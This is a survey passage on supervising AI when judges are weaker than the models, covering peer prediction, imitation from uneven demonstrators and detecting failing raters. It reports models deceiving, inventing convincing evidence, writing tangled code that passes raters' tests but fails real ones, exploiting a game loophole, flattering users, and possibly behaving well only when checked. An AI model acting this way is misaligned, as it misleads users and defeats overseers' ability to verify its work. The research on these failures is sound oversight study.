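Peer prediction can also score AI models' answers. This matters when no available judge is as capable as the model that wrote them. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several models answer a question, then use a separate and possibly much weaker model, which they call the expert, to measure how much one answer helps to predict another. An answer $A_s$ earns

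$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t),$$

where $A_t$ is another model's answer and the expert supplies the probabilities. If the expert gives $A_t$ a probability of 0.05 on its own and 0.20 after reading $A_s$, then $A_s$ earns $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The expert never has to decide whether either answer is right.

In the main training experiment, the answers came from four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used DPO on 120,000 pairs to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

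A weaker expert was often more useful for exposing deception. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can already guess much of what the other model will write, so the answer it reads has little effect on its prediction. A weak expert has to rely on that answer, so a misleading one damages its prediction more. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

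The scores are a much weaker guide to whether an individual answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.10 with the 0.135-billion-parameter expert and 0.19 with the best expert, which had 0.5 billion parameters. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low figures to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome. That explains only a little of the shortfall, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8.

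The correlation rose to 0.50 when average scores were compared with average accuracy across whole subjects, though part of that may reflect differences in difficulty between subjects. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### What a truthful equilibrium guarantees

Qiu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, so before anyone sees an answer, they assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers the group might give. Under this assumption, honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected reward.

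A shared prior is unrealistic, since people have different experiences and developers train models on different data. A second theorem lets priors differ, as long as each is drawn independently from the same population and the differences are bounded. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, so lying could bring at most a small expected gain. The intuition is that a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs is unlikely to work on a large and varied group.

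"Honest" here means that participants report the answer they privately hold, and neither theorem requires that answer to be correct. If every model learned the same false claim from its training data, each could report it sincerely and score well because its answer helps predict the others' answers. Drawing more models from the same population would make the equilibrium more secure but would not correct the claim.

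The theorems also consider only one participant deviating at a time. When Qiu and colleagues made two or three of four participants deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert rewarded the deceivers. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert still favoured honesty with two deceptive participants, but its results were mixed with three.

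## Learning from demonstrators of uneven skill

Unlike raters, who judge existing behaviour, demonstrators supply the behaviour that a model copies. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as learning how to act by observing and imitating one or more "proficient agents". In practice, some demonstrators are much more proficient than others. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, treats every recorded action as a correct example, regardless of the demonstrator's skill.

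Suppose ten people steer a robot to its charging point. At one junction, seven turn right, which is correct, and three turn left. A model that copies these proportions makes the wrong turn 30 per cent of the time. A model that always takes the most common action makes the correct turn every time, and so beats the average demonstrator. But if seven of the ten habitually turn left, the second model is always wrong. Errors also add up over a long task. Someone who chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time, and after a mistake the robot may be somewhere no demonstrator went.

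Most of the methods in the previous section compare people's labels on the same items. This is harder with demonstrations, because each person's early choices affect what happens next, so two demonstrators may never face the same situation. Several actions may also be equally good. A demonstration shows what someone did, which may differ from what they were trying to do. If a demonstrator knocks over a cup while reaching for a plate, behavioural cloning trains the robot to copy the mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers from the person's behaviour what reward they were probably pursuing, then trains a model to pursue it. This inference requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

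### The noisily rational model

Early work on reward learning assumed that people always chose the best option, according to *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023). Researchers now usually assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they tend to choose better actions but sometimes slip. The probability that a demonstrator takes action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, r(a'))},$$

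where $r(a)$ is the reward for the action and $\beta$ stands for the demonstrator's skill. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best action. If one of two actions is better by 1, a demonstrator with $\beta = 0.5$ chooses it 62 per cent of the time and one with $\beta = 3$ chooses it 95 per cent of the time. If it is better by 3, the weaker demonstrator's rate rises to 82 per cent, because the model makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

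With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward multiplied by $\beta$. Only that product affects behaviour, so a demonstrator with $\beta = 3$ and a reward difference of 1 behaves exactly like one with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 3. A developer can therefore compare people's skill only if those people share the same reward. If two people face the same choice, and the first picks the better action 62 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent, the second has six times the $\beta$ of the first, whatever the scale of the reward. If they faced different choices, the second person may have had an easier one. If the first person was looking for a safe route but the reward counts only speed, they will look unskilled.

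Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, estimate relative skill from how often each person errs on the same pair of options. They simulated two people with $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 1, then scaled the estimates so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to tell these two people apart, but much too large to estimate a value of 0.01 precisely.

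The model also covers only random mistakes. Some people always underestimate how long a job will take, and a learner that assumes noisy rationality might conclude that they like being late.

### Estimating skill while imitating

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method called ILEED that estimates skill without trying to work out a reward. When there are $N$ possible actions, it assumes that demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

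$$\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{N}.$$

$\pi^*$ is the skilled behaviour that the model should learn, and $\rho_i(s)$ is demonstrator $i$'s expertise in situation $s$, between 0 and 1. A demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 acts skilfully 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an action at random.

ILEED gives each demonstrator a number for each of several skills and uses a neural network to work out how much each skill matters in each situation. Training adjusts these numbers, the network and $\pi^*$ together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. As in the Dawid-Skene model, better estimates of people's skill improve the estimate of the right answer, and vice versa. But because the network generalises between similar situations, the demonstrators don't all have to face the same situations.

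Suppose there are four possible actions and only one is correct. A demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 picks it 92.5 per cent of the time and picks each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time. For a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.2, these figures are 40 and 20 per cent. If the expert goes right and two weaker demonstrators go left, the probability of these choices is $0.925 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.037$ if right is correct and $0.025 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.004$ if left is correct, so the evidence favours right by about nine to one.

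It can still be hard to infer both the demonstrators' skill and the right behaviour from their actions. If everyone takes the first of two actions 80 per cent of the time, they may all be experts at a task that calls for an 80–20 mixture, or the first action may always be right and everyone may have an expertise of 0.6. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can rule out such alternative explanations under certain conditions, one of which is that it is given in advance the skills each situation requires.

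The researchers tested ILEED on demonstrations by six people who remotely controlled a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Each person gave 50 demonstrations. The table shows the trained robot's success rate, in per cent, with ILEED and with a strong version of behavioural cloning.

| Demonstrators | Behavioural cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Two weakest | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Four weakest | 55.3 | 59.3 |
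| Two best | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 |

ILEED made no difference with all six people, the group in which skill varied most, so some of its advantage elsewhere may come from handling each person's occasional mistakes better rather than from telling good demonstrators from bad ones. A simulated test also suggests this. When ten demonstrators on a grid with moving obstacles all acted correctly 99 per cent of the time, ILEED scored 0.94 and behavioural cloning scored 0.63. ILEED's lead was larger, at 0.91 to 0.18, when nine of the ten acted almost at random.

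The table also shows that weak demonstrators' data can be worth keeping. The best pair's 100 demonstrations were more useful than the other four people's 200, but combining the two sets raised the success rate of behavioural cloning from 66 to 78 per cent.

ILEED can also combine different people's strengths. In another simulation, three demonstrators were each expert at one of three tasks and almost random at the other two. The trained model averaged 0.70 across the tasks, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. But when the demonstrators were right at least half the time on their weaker tasks, the best demonstrator did better than the model.

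### Mistakes that follow a pattern

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested ILEED on non-random mistakes. They trained simulated walking and swimming robots and saved each robot's behaviour early in training and at the end. Six artificial demonstrators then mixed the clumsy early behaviour with the skilled final behaviour in different proportions. ILEED did about as well as behavioural cloning on average, and sometimes worse.

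LEOS-IL estimates the quality of actions from who tends to perform them. Suppose two demonstrators each supply the same number of actions, and one acts skilfully 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Nine in ten skilful actions then come from the first demonstrator, so a program that learns to predict who performed an action also learns something about its quality. The method alternates between scoring actions and re-estimating each demonstrator's skill. The robot then practises in the simulator with these scores as its reward, while the method continues to refine them.

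As in the three-rater calculation, the estimates can come out reversed. To correct this, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five of the labels, and they reverse everything if most are wrong. Checking a single label worked about as well.

When demonstrators acted skilfully between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as every competing method that had to use the mixed data. It also did well when no demonstrator acted skilfully more than 15 per cent of the time. In the hardest of these cases, 57 per cent of the actions it first marked as skilful were clumsy, but practice and relabelling cut this to 8 per cent.

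These tests favoured LEOS-IL. All the demonstrators shared the same clumsy behaviour, as the method assumes, whereas real people have different bad habits. ILEED also couldn't use the simulator for training. And the researchers set the share of actions that LEOS-IL treats as skilful to the true average, which a developer wouldn't know.

### Learning from rankings

People who can't perform a task well may still recognise a good performance. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes T-REX, a method that uses this to train models that outdo their demonstrators. T-REX starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a reward model to score each moment so that better demonstrations have higher totals, using the Bradley-Terry formula to compare pairs. Cutting the demonstrations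 into short clips provides thousands of comparisons from as few as a dozen demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then trains a model to maximise the score. If the better demonstrations get further along a track, for example, the reward model can learn that distance is good, and the trained model may go further than any demonstrator did.

Most earlier inverse reinforcement learning looked for a reward that made the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so it reproduced their faults. T-REX only needs a reward that accounts for why some demonstrations are better than others. Trained on demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs, it beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored 0, compared with 13,235. With demonstrations by novice human players, it beat the best one in three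 of five games.

T-REX can work even when some of the rankings are wrong. When workers on Mechanical Turk compared videos of the gameplay, the majority was right on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked in simulated robot tasks when the researchers assumed that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones.

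Later that year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which removed the need for a person to rank the demonstrations.

1. Behavioural cloning produces a model that performs about as well as the average demonstrator.
2. The developer runs this model many times and replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones.
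3. D-REX ranks the noisier runs below the cleaner ones.
4. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking and trains a new model on it.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. With a simulated running robot, it scored 973, while the only demonstration scored 188. In the table-tennis game Pong, it did much worse than the demonstrator. Like the T-REX results, these figures are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower.

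A model that goes beyond its demonstrations may also act in ways that no demonstrator has shown to be acceptable. Both methods achieved very high scores in the game Q\*bert, where D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. D-REX also can't correct a mistake that every demonstrator makes. If they all take an unnecessary detour, the cloned model does too. Random actions then make the detour less common in the noisier runs, so D-REX may learn that detours are good.

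### Written demonstrations

After a language model learns to imitate demonstrations, training it on preference labels works much like T-REX, so the model can end up writing better than its demonstrators. Liu and colleagues add that a fixed set of demonstrations can't reflect later changes in what users want.

ILEED, LEOS-IL and D-REX were designed for actions in games and robotics, and their assumptions fit writing less well. ILEED would model a writer's mistake as a random choice of word, but weak writers tend to make plausible mistakes, such as repeating a popular misconception. If several writers repeat the same one, ILEED may classify it as skilled behaviour. The random words introduced by D-REX would mostly spoil the grammar, so a reward model trained on the results would learn to prefer fluent text and might learn nothing about whether the text is true.

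A simpler approach is to have several writers answer some of the same prompts and ask a specialist to rank the answers without seeing who wrote them. This measures writers on the actual work, whereas a writing test at hiring covers only a few prompts. The developer could also score writers separately by subject, since someone who explains tax law well may be poor at chemistry. The robot-arm results are a reason to keep some weaker writers, but the comparison is limited because a clumsy movement can still put the nut on the rod, whereas a clearly written answer that gives the wrong dose teaches the model that error.

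### Choosing whom to ask

Better judges usually cost more, so a developer has to decide when they are worth the money. When two options differ in reward by 1, a majority vote needs more than 40 independent people with $\beta = 0.5$ to be as reliable as one person with $\beta = 3$. If the difference is 5, a single person with $\beta = 0.5$ is right 92 per cent of the time, so there is much less reason to pay an expert.

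Freedman and colleagues turn this decision into a planning problem called active teacher selection. Their teachers compare options, as raters do, instead of demonstrating. The teachers all want the same thing but differ in $\beta$ and in price. At each step, the system either acts on what it has learned so far or pays a teacher it chooses to compare two options. It tracks how probable different rewards are and simulates possible futures to decide whether another answer is worth the price.

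Sometimes a less reliable teacher is more informative. In one example, a system recommends conferences to a student without knowing how useful each kind of paper is. A paper about a benchmark is worth 5, and a paper about an application might be worth 6 or 8. The best conference depends on which value is right. A nearly perfect expert will almost always say that the application paper is better in either case. A teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ would say so 62 per cent of the time if it is worth 6 and 82 per cent if it is worth 8, so the system can infer the size of the difference from how often the teacher makes mistakes.

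This advantage disappears if the teacher is too unreliable. The noisy professor in Freedman and colleagues' example has a $\beta$ of 0.01, so the two rates would be 50.25 and 50.75 per cent. Even after 10,000 answers, the standard error would be as large as the gap between the rates.

In simulations of this task, active selection earned more reward than the alternatives and learned the papers' values more accurately. A system that could choose when to ask but was given a random teacher usually failed to find the best conference. The other main comparison is weaker evidence because the methods in it could ask only the professor with a $\beta$ of 0.01.

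A second simulation, of a trial of two vaccines, treated three kinds of COVID-19 test as teachers, from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. Active selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. A strategy that never tested anyone scored slightly higher during the trial because it saved money, but it could not identify which vaccine worked.

The planning method is practical only for small problems. For language models, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a simpler procedure that picks which conversations to label and who should label them, allowing for the way people's judgment varies with context. The procedure estimated rewards better than methods that chose only the conversations, only the people, or neither. Any such system could rarely consult some groups if its estimates of their skill are biased, and Freedman and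 colleagues recommend auditing for this.

### Poor skill or a different goal

All these methods need some way to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't provide one. They model a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which contains all the person's skill and biases. The planner turns any reward into actions, which are all an observer sees.

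Consider someone who keeps losing at chess. Each row of this table explains every move.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Tries to win but plays badly |
| To lose | Usually finds a losing move, with occasional slips |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits, whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these moves | Chooses perfectly |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Always does the opposite of what they want |

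Watching more games doesn't help, because the explanations all predict the same behaviour in every possible position. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows all of this behaviour. Even then, for any reward, some planner would produce the same moves.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the player's moves. The "fixed habits" explanation needs little else, so it is close to the shortest possible. The second row is about as simple as the first, because a program can convert one into the other by reversing both the goal and how the planner responds to it. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a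 player wants to win or lose.

This part of the argument depends on using a programming language that can express such operations briefly, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the "fixed habits" one, because it has to specify exactly how the person falls short, and human biases are complicated. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

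One suggested repair is to count a program's running time as well as its length, but the "fixed habits" explanation remains just as competitive by that measure. Another is to treat apparent biases as sensible behaviour in the environment where humans evolved. This would require knowing a great deal about that environment, and it assumes that people want what evolution favoured, which they often don't.

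The other replies accept that assumptions must be added. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they define what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. Examples include noisy rationality and the reliable majority that Hosseini and colleagues need to get the sign of the reward right. ILEED assumes that skilled people agree and unskilled people act randomly. Beliaev and colleagues used it to estimate the skill of five groups of online chess players, and the estimates rose with the groups' official ratings. But ILEED's only input was the moves, so it would have ranked the groups in the same order if everyone had been trying to lose.

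Rankings also help only if we assume they are correct. The D-REX paper proves that rankings can narrow down the possible rewards, and that each random comparison would halve the possibilities on average, so about seven would eliminate 99 per cent. But the proof relies on the same assumption. A player who secretly wanted to lose might rank the lost games highest, and these rankings would point to the wrong goal. It is often reasonable to trust someone's judgment of a game more than their play, but that trust has to be based on something other than the games.

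Some researchers make weaker assumptions than noisy rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and others, who infer specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with preferences. They also see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. People constantly do something similar with one another and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone.

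How someone reaches a decision is another kind of evidence. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may have called because she wants his money and expects to win, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and believes from his confident manner that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, an inspector could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were good or poor. But the inspector would have to know what the program's variables stood for, which is much harder to establish in a human brain.

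A developer who hires demonstrators knows more about their goals than someone watching a stranger play chess, because the developer can explain the purpose of the work in the instructions. If the demonstrators accept that purpose, their broad goal is clear, but many details are still uncertain. If a writer adds a warning to every medical answer, the warnings may reflect good judgment, a misreading of the guidelines or uncertainty about the facts. The developer can ask the writer why, and can check whether the warnings disappear when the guidelines change. The writer's answers are useful evidence if the writer is honest and understands their own reasons.

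## Finding out when raters can no longer judge the work

A rater can pass a fair qualification test, work carefully and still become unreliable, because the answers change during training. Reinforcement learning favours answers that raters are likely to approve. As long as raters can spot most mistakes, this tends to favour correct answers. On harder questions, it may be easier for the model to learn to give wrong answers whose mistakes raters don't notice than to give correct ones.

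### How approval can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Raters approve 80 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so they approve 60 per cent overall. A quarter of the wrong answers contain an invented quotation. Raters approve 70 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the other wrong answers.

Training then raises the share of wrong answers that contain an invented quotation from a quarter to seven-eighths. Raters react to each kind of wrong answer as before, but they now approve 65 per cent of wrong answers overall. The following results assume that better writing also raises approval of correct answers to 85 per cent.

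| | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters approve | 60 | 75 |
| Answers that are correct | 50 | 50 |
| Approved answers that are correct | 67 | 57 |
| Raters' verdicts that are right | 70 | 60 |

Without an audit, the developer sees only the first row, which looks like progress. To fill in the others, experts have to check a random sample of answers from before and after training, whether or not raters approved them. If they check 200 from each model, the estimated change in correctness has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is enough to rule out a 15-point improvement, which would match the rise in approval, but not a 5-point one. With 1,000 from each, the margin is about four points.

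Hidden test questions can fail to show that raters can no longer judge the work. If the developer built the questions from the old model's answers, the raters will still get 70 per cent right. The answer key has to include recent answers from the model the raters are judging now.

### The first demonstration with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether this happens to real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

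For the reading task, the team hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups had passed a trial round and earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had been through reinforcement learning.

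The reading model was trained against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The team chose this reward because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

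| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the raters' error rate rose from 43 to 58 per cent, which is worse than chance.

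Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so raters relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58 per cent of the full set.

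### A challenge to the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that the reading model rarely had enough text to answer. A check using GPT-4o found about 87 per cent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passage. Training could therefore reward a plausible argument but had almost no way to reward a correct answer.

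In a rerun of the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. It had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. In another run with the newer model, but with the passages cut again and hidden from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The reply from Wen's team appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. The original paper mentions neither choice and presents the set-up as standard practice.

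The critique greatly weakens the reading result as evidence about ordinary training. The result is still informative about work that raters can't check, since a reward based on their verdicts would miss the same errors. The critique weakens the programming result less. About 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat either study with human raters, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would accept from the corrected model.

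### When people like the wrong answer

Later work has found similar gaps between ratings and results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings from a larger language model that simulated customers. They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only from the assistant.

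People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5 straight after deciding whether to buy. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64 per cent. The other assistant was trained on ratings that the simulated customers gave after seeing a simulated outcome. Its average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and its regret rate was 23 per cent. A developer could not have identified the better assistant from the immediate ratings, because they were almost equal.

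*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating. In a shopping test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading.

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

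The update added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial of the new model looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts. By Sunday 27 April, it could see the problem in early use and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let such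 problems block a launch, even when user trials look good.

Other studies suggest that users' liking for such answers isn't limited to one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's model Claude gave more thumbs up than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below the usual level when a user's values or actions did seem to have been distorted, but above it when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because people who have been misled often don't know it.

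These were mostly ordinary users or simulated customers. A trained rater with guidelines and a reason to look for mistakes may do better, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in paid rating work.

### Warning signs and how to measure them

The clearest warning is a gap between raters' approval and audited accuracy, which a developer can look for after each round of training. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes how to make a small audit more precise by sorting answers into groups based on the model's stated confidence and having people check some from each group. The stated confidence can be badly wrong and still be useful for sorting. Suppose half the answers are in a high-confidence group that is 80 per cent correct, and half in a low-confidence group that is 20 per cent correct. Checking 50 from each group gives an estimate of overall accuracy as precise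 as checking 156 answers chosen at random.

The auditors may also be unable to judge the work. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in long research reports written by AI. Each specialist had published in the field, chose the reports they felt most confident about and knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests. They were right on only 60.8 per cent of the test claims, whose answers the researchers already knew. Four-fifths of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed at least 24 per cent of the errors. An audit by these specialists would have made the reports look more accurate than they were.

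A second sign is that raters become more confident without becoming more accurate. The developer can ask raters how confident they are in each verdict and compare their answers with the audit results. Of 100 verdicts given with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 should be right. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained. However, the pay scheme discouraged them from choosing "unsure", so their stated confidence only roughly reflects what they believed.

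The third sign is that raters' verdicts improve with more time or better tools. A developer can send a random sample of items to a second group of equally skilled raters with no time limit, then compare both groups' verdicts with the audit. Even before the audit is finished, a large difference between the groups suggests that the usual time limit is too short. If extra time changes nothing, the raters may already be judging well, or they may lack knowledge that more time wouldn't give them.

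Better tools can make raters much more accurate. In the DeepFact study, AI agents challenged the specialists' verdicts and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided whether to change their verdicts. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from rechecking the same claims, but the specialists could clearly do better than their first verdicts.

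### Sandwiching

Once warning signs show that raters need help, researchers need a way to test whether a particular kind of help works. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a test now called sandwiching. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts, who can't do the task or reliably judge it on their own, and that of experts, who can judge the result. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't reliably use it as people want.

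Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the procedure in detail.

1. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, using whatever method is being tested. They can't consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the model is performing well.
3. The experts check whether they were right, and compare the result with what the model does under expert supervision.
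4. The researchers revise the method and try again.

Researchers mainly measure the gap between how well the model performs with non-expert supervision and with expert supervision. They also learn whether the non-experts knew when to stop, which matters because a developer working beyond all human expertise would have no expert to ask.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Their non-experts could chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model but couldn't retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words with a five-minute limit, too little time to read the whole story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

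| | Exam questions (% correct) | Timed reading (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| Person with model | 75 | 77 |
| Four people with model, answers combined | 78 | 86 |
| Published estimate for experts or untimed readers | 90 | 94 |

With the model's help, individuals closed a little over half of the gap to the experts on the exam questions, and slightly more on the reading task. They did this partly by questioning the model closely. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time so that the model couldn't produce arguments for its earlier answers. In the reading task, they asked for quotations, which they could look up in the story.

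Their confidence also rose. On the exam questions it went from 54 to 80 per cent, a larger increase than in accuracy. When the four people's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time on the exam questions and 88 per cent on the reading task. People who knew little about a subject sometimes accepted confident, plausible claims that were false, and a developer using this method on real work would have had no way to identify those errors.

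The experiment was small, starting with five people per task, and the researchers removed one from each group for scoring far higher than the others without help (84 and 89 per cent). The test needs people who don't know more than the model, but removing those who do also makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. Seeing the answers hardly improved their scores, but it showed them which strategies worked, and they could not get that feedback on questions without known answers.

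Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who know roughly what they want from a product but can't write or check a full specification. The design also suits more elaborate help, such as debate between two models. There is much less evidence from real development work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

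### Questions that nobody can check

Sandwiching can only measure success on questions that somebody can already answer, and that success might not carry over to other questions. A model may have seen many similar checkable questions in training, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge about their own model. Researchers also keep revising a method until the experts are satisfied, so it may work because it suits the errors that experts can see.

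In a comment on Cotra's post, one critic argued that the most likely failure is an answer that looks good to people without being good. The critic compared sandwiching to a contract between a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Although people have faced this problem for centuries, the critic still expected an owner who also knows the law to get a better contract.

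A capable model might also behave well only when someone can check its work. Testing it on checkable questions would then give false reassurance, no matter how many questions the researchers used.

Cotra agrees that answers that merely look good are a major problem. Her main reply is that researchers should test a method in many fields and with people at many levels of ability, while keeping the experts' knowledge out of the method. If it helps novices match students and also helps students match specialists, she sees no particular reason for it to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best specialists to slightly better. This argument is reasonable for a small step but weaker for a model far beyond every specialist. Researchers could test part of it now by checking whether methods work less well as the gap between the model and the non-experts grows.

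Cotra is much less sure about models that only pretend to behave well. She thinks milder versions would probably appear first in systems too weak to do serious harm, where researchers could study them. She also argues that other practical research at the time offered no better answer.

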